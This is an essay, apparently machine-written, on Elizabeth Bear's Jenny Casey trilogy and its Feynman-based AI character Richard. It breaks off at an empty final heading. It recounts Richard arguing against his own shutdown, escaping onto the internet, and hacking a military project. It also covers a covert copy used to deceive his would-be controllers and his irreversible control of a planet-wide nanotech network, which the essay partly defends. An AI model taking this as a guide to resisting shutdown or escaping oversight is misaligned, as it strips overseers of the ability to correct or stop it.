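# Elizabeth Bear's Jenny Casey Trilogy and Its Richard Feynman AI

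## How the trilogy was written and the world it describes

The Jenny Casey trilogy, by the American writer Elizabeth Bear, consists of the science fiction novels *Hammered* (2004), *Scardown* (2005) and *Worldwired* (2005). The story begins in 2062. Jenny Casey is a Canadian veteran of nearly fifty with a prosthetic arm and eye and a rebuilt nervous system. Her former commander wants her for a secret project that the Canadian military runs with a corporation called Unitek. The other central character is Richard, an artificial intelligence with the personality of the physicist Richard Feynman, who died in 1988. Richard starts as a fugitive program and ends as a mind present in machines, soil and people, and much of the plot depends on which of the human characters will trust it.

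Bear comes from Hartford, Connecticut, where *Hammered* opens. She studied English and anthropology at the University of Connecticut but did not take a degree. According to *Elizabeth Bear* (2020), a profile in the science fiction trade magazine Locus, she worked as a technical writer, stable hand and reporter before she turned to writing full-time in 2006. She has since won two Hugo Awards for her fiction, and most of her later series are fantasy.

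### From a novelette to three novels

Bear created Jenny Casey about ten years before the books. *Thoughts on Writing Hammered*, an essay she wrote for her publisher, dates the character to 1994, when Casey was the protagonist of a novelette. Bear gives the year as 1995 in *First Book Friday*, a later guest post on the novelist Jim C. Hines's blog, where she describes the early work as a "bad action novella", a much better short story called "Gone to Flowers", and reams of notes about Casey's past. She returned to this material now and then for years, but felt she was not yet a good enough writer to use it.

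Bear lost her job in 2001, just after the attacks of 11 September and around her thirtieth birthday. She told Locus in 2006 that she spent about a month watching daytime television and sending out résumés, then began to write to fill the time. A friend pointed her to an online workshop, where she joined a group whose members pushed one another to finish and submit stories. She completed a first novel by January 2002 and wrote five novels in two years, of which *Hammered* was the fourth.

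Bear wrote it on the floor of the spare bedroom in her best friend's house in Glastonbury, Connecticut, while she looked for work. Bear says she had told a friend that she wanted to write a book about trash, by which she meant things people throw away that are dented but could still be salvaged. Her stories usually start from a character with a problem, so she looked for one who fitted the idea and returned to Casey, who was older and sadder than the usual hero, with plenty of scars and too much compassion to give up.

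Bear realised that the story needed three volumes once she had added a gang lord, a drug war, some scientists, some politicians and police officers of doubtful ethics, and an alien derelict. She told Locus that the trilogy was a single novel written in stages. The end of *Hammered* was a place to pause, and she gave the whole the three-act structure of a thriller, with the low point at the end of *Scardown*, which she compared to *The Empire Strikes Back*. This made *Worldwired* difficult, since she had already used a very large threat and needed a climax to follow it. *Hammered* is therefore more a first act than a complete story, and the book reviewer Russ Allbery advised against reading it without the other two.

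Bear's agent, Jenn Jackson, sent the manuscript out after a round of revisions. In November 2003 Anne Groell, an editor at Bantam Spectra, bought *Hammered* and its two sequels. Bear had finished *Scardown* by then but had not started *Worldwired*. Spectra published all three paperbacks within about two years, which Groell later told Bear was its fastest turnaround from purchase to publication at the time. The publisher, now part of Penguin Random House, lists the dates as 28 December 2004 for *Hammered*, 28 June 2005 for *Scardown* and 29 November 2005 for *Worldwired*. *Hammered* has a copyright date of January 2005, which is probably why some accounts date the whole trilogy to that year. Hachette UK published a British edition of *Hammered* in April 2020, and Tantor released an audiobook in September 2022.

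Bear won the John W. Campbell Award for Best New Writer in 2005. The next year, all three volumes of the trilogy together won the Locus Award for Best First Novel, which readers of the magazine decide by vote. This agrees with Bear's own view of the books as one novel. The list of winners that Locus (2006) printed on the day of the ceremony has "Hammered/Scardown/Worldwired" as one entry. The awards database sfadb does too, and places the trilogy ahead of John Scalzi's *Old Man's War* and David Marusek's *Counting Heads*. However, Lightspeed's *Elizabeth Bear*, an interview from about 2011, credits the award to *Hammered* alone.

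In February 2006, Bear told the blog Out of the Blogosphere that she might write another novel in the same setting, with the working title *Spindrift*, because she still had aliens she wanted to play with. The series has remained a trilogy. Bear told Lightspeed that Casey's story had reached closure and that continuing it would have meant destroying Casey's life again. By then she had returned to the series only once, in a short story about how Casey met the gang lord.

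### What Bear wanted the books to do

Much of *Hammered* grew out of Bear's old irritation with cyberpunk, a branch of science fiction that peaked in the 1980s and deals with computer networks, powerful corporations and people with machine parts. She had loved it from the start, but it bothered her that writers had largely left the consequences of working cyberware (the machine parts) unexplored. For example, a soldier surgically wired for faster reflexes would have to live in that body for the next twenty-five years.

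Jenny Casey is a cyborg. Military doctors rebuilt her after a crash that nearly killed her, and implants in her brain give her enhanced combat reflexes. By 2062 the implants are degrading. She is in constant pain, is recovering from an addiction to military drugs, and avoids sleep. Bear knew before she began writing that Casey was disabled and that the disability had to be the core of the story, so the implants that make Casey useful to an army are also part of her medical history.

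In the same essay, Bear wrote that her favourite science fiction is "the literature of testing to destruction", meaning books that take an idea or a problem, push it until it breaks, and then explore the mess. She used the phrase again with Locus in 2006, and in Publishers Weekly's *Elizabeth Bear Writes Where the Technology Breaks* (2019) she described putting an idea in a hydraulic press to see what happens when it shatters. She plots in a similar way, telling Out of the Blogosphere that she keeps breaking things until she can see no way out, and then tries to write the end of the book. Bear remarked that cautious people are harder to destroy, and Casey suits the method because she makes huge, honest mistakes that follow from her character.

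Bear made Casey middle-aged, cynical and hard-drinking in reaction to the convention that a protagonist must be young, pretty, special and a little naive. Over the years she tried to write Casey in the third person and past tense but could not make it work, so Casey's chapters stayed in the first person, as if a veteran were telling war stories.

Bear's essay on *Hammered* covers climate change, cyberspace, medicine, detective fiction and the alien derelict, but does not mention Richard, the AI. She came closest to explaining where he fits when she told Locus that the trilogy is a deliberate tour of the previous thirty years of science fiction, with a cyberpunk thread, a military thread and a singularity thread. In science fiction, the singularity is the point at which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence and the future stops being predictable. As a self-aware program on the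 loose, Richard belongs most naturally to the singularity thread, though Bear did not say so.

The omission is odd because Bear dedicated *Hammered* to Feynman and to Robert L. Forward (1932–2002), an American physicist who worked on gravitational waves and methods of interstellar travel and also wrote science fiction.

Feynman (1918–1988) was one of the best-known scientists of the twentieth century. As a young man he worked on the atomic bomb at Los Alamos, where he amused himself by opening his colleagues' safes. He taught for most of his career at the California Institute of Technology, and shared the 1965 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and matter interact. The wider public knew him for his lectures, for a bestselling book of anecdotes, *"Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!"* (1985), and for his part in the inquiry into the loss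 of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. At a televised hearing he put a piece of the shuttle's rubber seal into ice water and showed that it lost its spring in the cold. He played the bongo drums, distrusted authority and had a way of talking that readers of his books recognise at once.

Neither Bear's essay, *First Book Friday*, nor her published interviews with Locus, Out of the Blogosphere, Lightspeed and Publishers Weekly explain why she chose Feynman. The best evidence is her dedication, which shows only that she admired him. It is easy to see how he might be useful to a novelist, particularly in a story about scientists who work for an army.

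Richard is a Persona, a personality that its makers modelled on a particular person. An upload would be a copy of the person's actual mind. The SF Encyclopedia entry *Bear, Elizabeth* describes Feynman as "Uploaded into an AI", but Claire Brialey, who reviewed the trilogy for Strange Horizons, more accurately called Richard an AI persona. Nobody in the books preserved Feynman's brain, and Richard has Feynman's manner but is not a continuation of his life.

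### The world in 2062

Global warming has badly altered the trilogy's Earth, which can sustain life for only about one more century, according to the synopses in Penguin Random House's *Jenny Casey Series*. That deadline drives the politics. Governments want starships in case they need to move people elsewhere, and whoever gets there first will have a large say in who goes.

The United States is not among the leading competitors. A fundamentalist Christian government has ruled it, and the SF Encyclopedia calls Bear's picture of that government's actions realistic and "exceedingly unpleasant". There has also been war on American soil, and Casey was one of the Canadian soldiers who served there in a United Nations peacekeeping force. She lives in a garage in Hartford, in a neighbourhood where a crime lord has more authority than the police.

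With America weakened, the main powers are Canada, the European Union, PanMalaysia, the Latin American Union, and PanChina, a Chinese-led alliance with global ambitions. Canada and PanChina matter most to the plot because they are racing each other to the stars. Canada's first working starship is the *Montreal*. Brialey wrote in Strange Horizons that she at first suspected Bear was Canadian, because American novelists so seldom give Canada a leading role.

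Both the race and the medicine depend on alien technology that explorers found on Mars. It is the source of the trilogy's nanotech, machines too small to see that can work inside a human body. Human engineers have learned to use this technology faster than they have learned to understand it. The rest of the technology, including communication implants, space elevators and artificial limbs, is more familiar. Brialey thought that none of it was new to science fiction but that it was all plausible in its setting.

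By *Worldwired*, which takes place in 2063, an asteroid strike on Toronto has made the state of the planet much worse.

### Jenny Casey and the people around her

Casey's full first name is Genevieve, and some people in Hartford know her as Maker. She has French-speaking and Native Canadian ancestors, flew for the special forces, and holds the rank of master warrant officer. Bear worked out her date of birth as 30 September 2012, which makes her a month short of fifty when *Hammered* begins. She is hiding from the government she served, which wants her back because the body it rebuilt for combat is well suited to piloting a starship.

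Frederick Valens, the officer responsible for that rebuilding, comes to find her. Brialey observed that he first appears to stand for the whole military-industrial complex and only later becomes a person with private motives. Elspeth Dunsany, also middle-aged, is an AI researcher who went to prison over her earlier work and now has an offer to repeat it legally under supervision. She fits Bear's idea of trash about as well as Casey does, because the authorities discarded her and then found they still had a use for her.

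Gabriel Castaign, usually called Gabe, served with Casey and has become a scientist and programmer. At least two women in the story are romantically interested in him. His daughters, Leah and Genie, belong to the trilogy's younger generation. Brialey found more hope in that generation than in its elders.

The large supporting cast includes Razorface, the Hartford crime lord; Mitch Kozlowski, a decent policeman who bends rules; and Casey's sister Barbara, who is sleeker, more successful and at least as dangerous as Casey. Alberta Holmes manipulates many people without their knowledge, Constance Riel becomes prime minister of Canada, and Xie Min-xue, a Taiwanese pilot, finds that leaving Earth does not free him from his government. Nearly all of them want something from one another before Richard enters the story, and his arrival gives several of them new goals.

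### The editors' note

Each volume opens with a note from fictional editors, who present the book as history. In the fiction, they prepared it years after the events, turning archived interviews with Casey and other material into a narrative.

The device suits the way Bear tells the story. Casey narrates in the first person, as an interviewee would. Most of the other major characters get chapters in close third person, which a reader can take as the editors' reconstruction. Scene headings give dates, places and times, like labels in an archive. Allbery found the headings so crowded that he stopped reading them and then missed information he needed.

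The frame also reveals that the world survives the dangers described in the synopses, since there are still editors and archives. Brialey considered the frame well-worn but encouraging, because it lets the world the characters helped shape continue after the last page.

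## Hammered: an AI built for the military and loose on the internet

Elspeth Dunsany, the AI researcher, leaves Lake Simcoe Military Prison in Ontario on 1 September 2062, three days after the story begins. In the opening pages of *Hammered* she folds her coveralls for the last time and puts on jeans and a peach-coloured shirt, which seem garish to her after twelve years in prison surrounded by blue, grey and khaki. She teases the guard for being in such a hurry to see her go.

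### Dunsany's refusal

Dunsany was jailed for violating the Military Powers Act, according to a review on the site Cloggie. Reviewers differ slightly on what she did. Megan Baxter, in Smorgasbook's *Hammered by Elizabeth Bear* (2014), writes that Dunsany would not turn over to the military a working AI based on Richard Feynman. (Baxter also writes that she was in jail for "decades", but in the novel it is twelve years.) The Cloggie reviewer writes that she refused to build a "tame" AI for Unitek. Claire Brialey, in Strange Horizons, writes more broadly that a group of scientists created a type of AI that got at least one of them locked up.

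These accounts are compatible, since Unitek and the Canadian military are partners, but they suggest different motives. Dunsany seems to have both kept a finished mind from the army, which suggests she wanted to protect it, and refused to build an obedient version, which suggests she objected to the whole project. Baxter's account explains why Richard is still free in 2062, and the Cloggie account explains why Frederick Valens, the officer behind the project, still needs Dunsany.

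Valens brings Dunsany back to do the work she refused to do twelve years earlier, this time legally and under supervision. The Cloggie reviewer says she lets him recruit her because she wants to get out of prison and her father is dying. Neither reason involves a change of mind about the project.

Asking for a "tame" AI makes sense only if a working AI might have aims of its own, and Dunsany's first one clearly does.

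### The game

Richard is at large on the internet while Dunsany packs her things. A multiplayer online game offers its best players a chance to pilot a virtual starship. Richard enters the game and begins to suspect, correctly, that it is more than entertainment. The people behind the game are using it to find pilots for a real ship.

The recruiters have a good reason to look for pilots in a game. SMSA's *Hammered by Elizabeth Bear*, a review from a library in Sydney, explains that the new starships depend on the technology from Mars, which came from two alien spacecraft. Flying one takes skills that, in Brialey's words, "no one on Earth has yet needed to use", so there are no experienced candidates. A game can test and rank many people cheaply, but it also has to admit strangers, and Richard is among those who get in.

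The SMSA reviewer says Richard tries to hack into Valens's project. Emily M., a Goodreads reviewer, calls him as good at breaking and entering as his namesake, a nod to the safes Feynman cracked at Los Alamos. Richard has a more practical motive than Feynman had, because the people running the project wanted to own him.

Baxter notes that several of the characters want to know why the military is spending so much on its new pilot programme. Casey's old friend Gabe Castaign has taken a job with Valens in Toronto and brought his two daughters, one of whom is making what Baxter calls an "interesting friend" online. The friend is presumably Richard, which would make one of the first people to trust him a child who likes his company and has no use for a weapon or a starship.

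### What kind of mind Richard is

Most reviewers agree with Brialey that Richard is a persona, not an upload of Feynman's mind as the SF Encyclopedia describes him. Baxter, Allbery and the SMSA and Cloggie reviewers all describe the AI or its personality as "based on" Feynman or his personality. The encyclopedia mentions Richard in half a sentence in an entry on Bear's entire career, and it capitalises "Uploaded" as it does other terms that have their own entries. The word was probably chosen as the nearest standard label.

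The dates also favour a persona over an upload. Dunsany went to prison in about 2050, so uploading Feynman would have required a brain preserved for some sixty years. She could have built a persona from just a good record of how he talked and thought, and Feynman left an unusually good one in his lectures, recordings and memoirs. The work would also suit her, since Goodreads reviewers describe her as a psychiatrist or psychologist as well as a programmer.

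The two readings lead to very different ideas of who Richard is. An upload would remember Los Alamos because its memories came from a man who had been there. On a common philosophical view, a person survives if their memories and character continue, so an upload would have a serious claim to be Feynman. Dunsany would then have brought back a dead man without asking him, and the army would be demanding obedience from a Nobel laureate. The claim could still be disputed, since a program can run in two places at once and both copies could hardly be the same man.

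As a persona, Richard has no claim to Feynman's past. He may talk about Los Alamos in the first person, but he knows about it from the record, as a biographer would. His life began in Dunsany's laboratory. He isn't obliged to keep Feynman's promises, and he doesn't deserve credit for Feynman's physics.

This matters to anyone in the novel who has to decide whether to trust him. Feynman's biography would be Richard's track record if he were an upload, but because he is a persona, it shows only what Dunsany was aiming at. People have to judge Richard by what he does. The likeness may also be inexact. Allbery found the portrait somewhat fannish and suggested that a reader could attribute this to the AI's creator within the story. In that case, some of what looks like Feynman in Richard is Dunsany's idea of Feynman.

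Whether Richard is an upload or a persona also affects whether he is "emergent", meaning a self-aware mind that appears in a system whose makers did not directly design one. An upload could not be emergent, because the mind would have existed before the machine did. Richard could be an emergent persona only if his makers had not intended to create a self-aware mind, for example if they had written a program to imitate Feynman's conversation and then found that it was self-aware.

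Dunsany chose the AI's personality and seems to have created a real mind deliberately. Baxter describes a working AI that she would not give up, which sounds like a success. In Brialey's account, the scientists who made this type of AI now have jobs making it again, and an accident would be hard to repeat on demand.

Dunsany was in prison and had no say in whether Richard broke into a game, made friends there or took an interest in Unitek's secrets. His curiosity was in a sense planned, since a Feynman without it would be a poor likeness, but the things he became curious about were not. "Emergent" therefore describes his aims better than his origin. The tame AI presents the same difficulty, because Dunsany can decide what sort of character it starts with, but that doesn't determine what it will want once it has experience of the world.

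### Jenny Casey's body

In a passage that one Goodreads reader copied out, Jenny Casey recalls selling her body "first on the street, then to the army once I got old enough". She enlisted by choice, so far as a girl in that position has one, but had no say in what the army's doctors did after she nearly died. *Hammered by Elizabeth Bear*, a review on the literary blog The Mumpsimus, describes her as a woman who survived "by having her body reconfigured against her will into a weapon".

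The first scene shows how Casey's rebuilt nervous system works as a weapon. Someone starts kicking at her door at three in the morning. She draws her gun, which recognises her palm print and switches itself on. The air thickens in her lungs and her heartbeat slows. She is at the edge of what she calls combat-time, when she can react at inhuman speed. The visitor is her friend Razorface, the crime lord, so she stops short of it, but she still suffers cold sweat, a trembling hand and hours of sickness. Casey says that the only thing worse than coming down from combat-time is going up to the edge and backing off.

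The rest of her hardware is aging. Her left arm, from just below the shoulder, is a twenty-year-old Canadian Army prosthesis made of dull, scratched steel, with hydraulics that catch on her sweater. Her left knee and hip contain ceramic. She shivers when the thermostat reads 27°C, and she still feels pain in the hand she lost a quarter of a century ago. The Cloggie reviewer mentions the damage the arm does to her shoulder and back, where the metal joins her body.

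Only a few people survived this kind of enhancement, according to the SMSA review, and Casey functions better than any of the others. One survivor has what the novel calls induced autism, caused by overstimulation. Bear had complained that cyberpunk ignored the consequences of working cyberware, and in Hammered she depicts many of them.

### The Hammer and the players

Razorface has come because one of his boys is dying. Mercedes, who is twelve or perhaps fourteen, has swallowed a small yellow pill with a fine red line across it. Its official names are Rigathalonin and Hyperex, but Casey and her fellow soldiers called it the Hammer. Two licensed companies make it under contract, mainly for the Canadian army but also for the American forces. The drug is classified, and Casey can't see how a street gang got hold of it.

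She injects epinephrine into the boy's heart, which keeps him alive, but his mind is gone. The dose worries her because she has seen soldiers collapse like this after weeks of taking the drug on the front line, but never after a single tablet. Either Mercedes was allergic or something is wrong with the pills.

The batch of pills is tainted, and a Goodreads reader, Wealhtheow, explains in one sentence that Unitek put them on the street to test them. She complains that the novel spends half its length on a story she could tell so briefly. Other readers on the site wondered what the drug had to do with the starships at all.

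The complaint about the plotting is fair, since it keeps Hartford and Toronto apart for a long time, but the two halves share an idea. Mercedes was tested without knowing it, and so are the people playing the starship game. Brialey calls these players young adults, so they are older than Mercedes was, and a game is a far gentler test than a bad pill. But they can't agree to become candidates for a military programme if they believe they are playing for fun.

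Science fiction readers would have recognised the device from Orson Scott Card's *Ender's Game* (1985), in which a gifted boy fights a series of simulated battles and learns afterwards that he was commanding a real fleet. Bear's game only picks out people with the right talents. Casey's case is the best indication of what might happen to them next, because the military wants her for the same job.

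### The soldier and the AI

Valens wants Casey, much as he wants the AI he has ordered, for an exceptional ability that he can direct. He can pressure her because her implants are failing and may soon kill her, and he offers to overhaul them if she joins his project. Casey once sold herself to the army, but now, at forty-nine, she has little choice about serving. Goodreads reviewers variously describe the arrangement as coercion, treatment with strings attached, and conscription.

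Casey depends on the army because it rebuilt her in a way that only it can maintain. The changes that made her useful also made it hard for her to leave. She hid from Valens in Hartford for years, but his modifications were still in her body. A tame AI would give the army the same kind of control more neatly, since its obedience would be built in from the start.

Richard does not fit the pattern, because he never served. The army demanded him but did not get him, so if anyone is a conscript, it is the second AI that Dunsany has agreed to build. Valens has no failing body to repair or dying father to exploit in Richard's case, so for most of *Hammered* the fugitive program is freer than either of the women.

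The comparison is also weak on consent. The surgeons overrode wishes that Casey already had, but an AI that Dunsany designs to be obedient would have no earlier wishes to override. One could conclude that making such an AI does no harm, or find it more disturbing than what happened to Casey, since she can at least say that somebody wronged her and a fully obedient AI would never think to. Dunsany's years in prison suggest that she would take the second view, though she still goes to work for Valens.

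In Valens's defence, the operation that turned Casey into a weapon also saved her life, whereas the AI did not need saving. The Mumpsimus reviewer at first shared Casey's hatred of Valens, but gradually stopped and then began to question her other judgements. Casey is a persuasive narrator with good reason to be angry, but she sometimes knows less about her enemies than she thinks. Baxter points out that one of the three people she regards as villains turns out to have died decades ago.

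During the novel, Casey and the AI come to share her brain. A retailer's synopsis of *Hammered* says the battle over her is fought on the streets, on the internet and in the wiring of her nervous system. In another passage quoted on Goodreads, Casey jokes that every girl dreams of sharing "her highly augmented brain" with an artificial intelligence of the opposite gender, and falls asleep wondering how the census would abbreviate it.

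Casey eventually accepts the treatment, on the condition that she keep a visibly metal hand. Emily M. was struck by this insistence and by Casey's reluctance to let anyone "fix" her. The book ends with several of the main characters in space, looking at the Earth and at the ship that will take them away from it.

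## Scardown and Worldwired: from fugitive program to worldwide mind

Richard leaves Earth in Jenny Casey's neural implants. *Change for the Machines*, Tania Honey's (2015) doctoral thesis on cyborgs, describes how he gets there. While Casey is in hospital for the surgery she accepted in *Hammered*, Gabe Castaign hacks into the patient-care system and passes a copy of Richard into her new implants. The original stays in Unitek's network for Valens to catch, so that Valens will think he controls the AI. The copy travels with Casey to the *Montreal* and moves into the ship's computer once they are in space.

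Casey's friends put Richard in her implants to protect her from Valens, whose plan for her upgrade included a Trojan, hidden software that would disable her once she had trained some younger pilots. Richard could fight it from the inside, though he still has not found it when *Hammered* ends. But Dunsany told Casey about the arrangement only after Richard was already there. Honey notes that Casey seems to have had no say, and thinks this was little better than the way Valens treated her. That is a bit hard on Dunsany and Castaign, given their motive, but they did put another mind in her head without asking. Something similar happens to the whole planet at the end of *Scardown*.

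The copying also means that there are at least two Richards, who share a past up to the moment of copying and can develop differently afterward. It is less clear whether there are other AIs. Dunsany built several before she went to prison, but according to Honey only Richard was ever more than a chatbot. Allbery mentions "the AIs" in his review of *Worldwired*, which could mean copies of Richard or something new from Dunsany's laboratory. Most reviewers write as if there were one Richard, presumably the free one.

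### The race and its pilots

In *Canada as a Superpower in Elizabeth Bear's Science Fiction* (2017), Milda Danytė collects the novels' scattered hints about why the starship race is so bitter. Paul Perry, scientific adviser to the Canadian prime minister, Constance Riel, warns her of dangerous changes in ocean currents and algae. He is a refugee from Britain, which froze when the Gulf Stream failed. People might be able to restore the Earth, but only in a century or two, and the ships could carry very few of them to safety before then. When Valens tells Casey what he thinks this means: "Our kids or their kids. That's all it is," she asks him about everyone who gets left behind.

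Neither government will let the other go first, and the Cloggie reviewer notes that PanChina is especially aggressive in sabotaging its rival. Both are short of pilots, who have to plug themselves into their ships. According to Romie Stott's *Book Review* of *Scardown* in the magazine Reflection's Edge, pilots need both neural augmentation and the drug Hammer to be fast enough for hyperspace.

The surgery makes the pilots military assets and seriously harms some of them. PanChina's version leaves every pilot so sensitive to touch and noise that none of them can live with their families again. The five pilots on its new ship have soundproofed bunks and more privacy than the rest of the crew. The Canadian surgeons do it better, but one of their earlier pilots, Koske, shakes and cries at a light touch, and one teenage recruit never wakes from a coma that nobody can explain. Casey had accepted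 a 30% chance of ending up on a ventilator. In *Scardown* she trains the next group, which includes Castaign's daughter Leah and Valens's granddaughter Patty.

With the Trojan, Valens wanted to be able to switch off a pilot who disobeyed, which takes this kind of ownership further than an ordinary air force's power to ground one. The same implants also gave Richard access, so the army did not fully control the link it had built to its pilots.

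Danytė credits Richard with repeatedly solving problems in the Canadian space programme, so he is now helping the army that Dunsany kept him from. He does this by choice and alongside people he knows. He also talks to one of the Chinese pilots, probably Xie Min-xue, over the machine links. A Canadian security officer could reasonably call this contact with the enemy, but it also gives two countries on the edge of war an informal channel. The pilot later testifies on Canada's behalf.

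### Toronto

On 21 December 2062 an asteroid launched from the Chinese side destroys Toronto, the rest of southern Ontario and nearby parts of the United States. Richard, who "habitually took refuge in numbers", puts the dead at about twenty million, one in three Canadians and one in twenty-five Americans. These proportions fit the populations of about thirty million for Canada and 250 million for the United States that Sauve (2006), in *The Jenny Casey Trilogy, Elizabeth Bear*, took from the third volume. Sauve could not see how a country as small as Canada had become a superpower. The impact also damages or destroys thirteen nuclear reactors, and their fallout drifts as far as Iceland.

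Riel first considers a nuclear strike on China but soon drops the idea, because the European Union and the United Nations would condemn it and Canada would become a "rogue state". In the meantime, Casey wonders aloud to Richard whether the prime minister wants her to "kill a few million Chinese civilians for her". Her suspicion is reasonable, since she flies the most powerful machine Canada has. Richard has been in that machine's computer since the end of *Hammered*, so he might well have been able to obstruct such an order even before anyone released the nanotech.

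Leah Castaign dies trying to save the city. Danytė writes that she sends her shuttle against the asteroid and lessens the impact. Stott, in a second review for Reflection's Edge, this one of *Worldwired*, says that a spaceship full of alien-engineered nanomachines followed the asteroid down. If both are describing the same flight, Leah delivered the nanotech herself. That would explain why Megan Baxter, in Smorgasbook's *Worldwired by Elizabeth Bear* (2015), says that the nanotech's release came "at great and painful cost".

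### The nanotech release

A large impact throws up dust and smoke that can block sunlight for months or years, and the trilogy's Earth is already failing. Baxter calls releasing the nanotech under Richard's control the only way to limit the atmospheric damage. The release does not prevent all of the damage. When Riel and Valens visit the ruins nine months later, which would be September, dirty snow covers the rubble and the stump of the CN Tower.

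Danytė, Stott and Baxter do not say who gave the order, though PanChina blames Canada. The nanomachines arrived soon after the asteroid, so there was no time for a vote in the United Nations or even in the Canadian parliament. The decision must have been made by a few people in the Canadian government and aboard its ships, together with Richard, who would have to run the machines.

In *Worldwired*, PanChina accuses Canada before the United Nations of infecting the biosphere. The charge is easy to dismiss because PanChina has a strong motive to change the subject. It has just lost the argument about twenty million deaths and is trying to block Canada's case over the asteroid, which it attributes to "rogue factions".

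The charge is still serious. The people of PanChina had not thrown the asteroid, and nobody asked them whether they wanted alien machines in their soil. Nobody asked people in Europe, PanMalaysia or Latin America either, and they had no part in the quarrel. The AI who controlled the machines lived on a Canadian warship and was close to its pilot. If PanChina had released them under its own AI's control, Riel would surely have called it an attack.

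Canada can reply that consent was impossible to get. Doctors treat an unconscious patient without permission when waiting would be fatal, because they assume the patient would want to live. Dust in the upper atmosphere crosses borders, so the Chinese stood to benefit from the release along with everyone else. On this view, Canada helped the rest of the world while its own largest city was burning.

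The medical comparison fits the first few days better than what followed. A doctor's emergency powers end when the patient wakes up and can refuse treatment, but the machines were everywhere by the time the world could refuse them. Casey's history is a closer parallel, since the surgeons who saved her life also left her dependent on the army. Canada and Richard had better motives than Valens, but they left the Earth similarly dependent.

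The claim that releasing the nanotech was necessary also has a weakness. Richard was the obvious one to work out that it was the only remedy, since he understood the machines and could calculate faster than anyone else. If he did, the one who judged the release necessary also gained the most from it. He may have been right, but the others would have had little chance to check his figures in time.

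Releasing the nanotech under Richard's control was in effect a decision to trust him for good, because it is hard to see how anyone could have reversed it. Nobody could gather up machines too small to see from a whole planet, and the practical way to stop them would be to send an order through Richard. A recall would therefore have worked only with his cooperation, and people would be most likely to want one if they had stopped trusting him.

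Still, I think the case for the release is stronger than the case against it, if the danger was as great as Baxter says.

The alternative was to let the climate collapse for everyone, including those who would have objected. Canada is easier to fault for not offering other governments a share in overseeing the machines once the worst was over. PanChina's complaint brought the matter before the United Nations.

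### The worldwire

By *Worldwired*, the nanotech has become a network, and Richard lives in it. Stott says he appears on almost every page, because he is in computers, in the ground and in most of the characters' heads. He gives advice, carries messages and sometimes seems to know as much as the author. Casey is connected to the same network, and Penguin Random House describes her mind as able to be "everywhere and anywhere at once".

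Being in someone's head seems to mean that Richard can talk to them, as he talks to Casey. None of the reviewers describes him taking over a person's body or will. But carrying messages also gives him power, because people who get their news and advice through him cannot easily tell if he has left something out, and several of them are making decisions that affect whole countries.

Richard works mainly on the climate. The immediate task is to limit the effects of the impact, but he and Casey also look for a way to reverse decades of earlier damage. His plan includes experimental methods of restoring the Gulf Stream and removing poisons from the sea. If it works, the Earth will be livable again and the starship race will lose much of its purpose. The plan also makes Richard very hard to do without, since any government that wanted to shut him down would have to consider the effect on the oceans.

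### The shiptree and the birdcage

Meanwhile, two alien ships have arrived near the *Montreal*. The *Montreal*'s scientists call one the shiptree and the other the birdcage, after their shapes. Human engineers had copied the craft that the aliens, known as the Benefactors, left on Mars. The aliens produce patterns of light and sound that nobody can interpret.

The work of translating falls to a team that includes Charlie Forster, who studies alien life; Leslie Tjakamarra, who studies alien signs; and the linguist Jeremy Kirkpatrick. Richard helps mostly by connecting them with one another and with events on Earth, rather than simply translating, as a computer in an older space story might. Allbery liked that there are few shortcuts to communication and that some of the aliens remain a mystery.

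The aliens also complicate the question of trust, because the nanotech comes from their technology. Richard may be honest about his own intentions and still not know what the aliens intended. They gave humanity the means to build starships without explaining why, and Allbery complains that Bear never fully resolves how they interact with the nanotech network. This makes PanChina's objection to alien machines in the biosphere seem more reasonable, whatever its motives for raising it.

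### The United Nations hearings

Nine months after the strike, Valens still wants revenge, but Riel insists on trying the law first, to show that Canada is civilised. Casey, her fellow pilots and the Chinese pilot who had been in contact with Richard testify against the Chinese government. The pilots are now valuable for what they witnessed, and Richard's friendships on the Chinese side prove as useful to Canada as his engineering.

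Canada's enemies also have a witness, General Janet Frye, who leads an extreme Canadian party and hopes to replace Prime Minister Riel. Toby Hardy, the head of Unitek, has drawn Frye into a Chinese and American scheme to discredit Riel. Frye changes her mind at the last moment, partly because of a talk about loyalty with a teenage pilot, and testifies under oath about Hardy and the American agent he introduced her to. Gunmen then open fire and kill her, and Casey and others barely save Riel.

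Danytė treats this scene as the climax of the novel. It ruins the conspirators, but neither Frye's confession nor the shooting bears on whether Canada had the right to release the nanotech. When PanChina loses the political fight, its best argument seems to be lost too.

Riel then carries out Richard's plan. PanChina must pay reparations so large that it can no longer afford an aggressive military or space programme, a new treaty organisation will keep the peace, and the work on the oceans will go ahead. Danytė calls the reparations enormous, and sees the strongest sign of Canadian moderation earlier, when Riel gives up the nuclear strike and tries the law first. Richard also has a conflict of interest that would normally require a human official to stand aside, because PanChina had complained about his control of the nanotech and he then wrote the plan that disarmed it.

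### Why people trust Richard

Dunsany was the first to trust Richard. Honey describes how Dunsany, before her arrest, told him that she had to shut him down. He objected that this would be murder. She replied that he had no soul and was only patterns of electricity in a crystal, and he answered that she was patterns of electricity in meat. She let him escape onto the internet. Leah came to know him as a friend in a game, and Casey had him in her own head. By the time of the asteroid, the people closest to the decision had known him for months or years, and he had not betrayed them.

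That is good evidence of how Richard treats his friends, but weaker evidence of how he would treat strangers, and most of the people who now live with his machines are strangers to him. His contact with the Chinese pilot is some evidence that he would treat them well, because he dealt decently with someone on the other side. He has also been deceptive. The trick with the two copies depended on fooling Valens, though Valens was hardly owed the truth.

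Green Man Review's *Elizabeth Bear's Hammered, Scardown, and Worldwired* notes that Richard has free will, which the novels present as a matter of his being a "moral creature", although Bear does not develop the idea much further. A moral creature can tell right from wrong and act on the difference, so people can reason with Richard and blame him if he does wrong. He can also refuse orders. The tame AI that Unitek wanted would have been only as good as the people giving it orders, who included Alberta Holmes. Richard's independence protects the world from Unitek but leaves the world relying on his judgement.

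He is frank about this when he turns down Canada's offer of citizenship, saying, "I can't guarantee I will take the commonwealth's side." Someone who wanted to lull the Canadians would have accepted. He may also have been thinking of the Military Powers Act, which lets the prime minister force almost anyone into military service. But citizenship would have placed him under at least one country's laws, and without it he answers to no particular court.

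The AI still cannot do everything alone. He needed Riel to carry out his peace plan, and he could not make the aliens intelligible. Frye's dealings with Hardy and the attack on Riel both went ahead even though the AI was present nearly everywhere, which suggests that he either doesn't see everything or chooses not to look. Claire Brialey writes in Strange Horizons that he "helps to determine whose side everyone else is on", and much of his influence comes from persuading people. They can still refuse his advice, though they have no obvious way to remove him from the soil.

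## What critics and readers made of the AI

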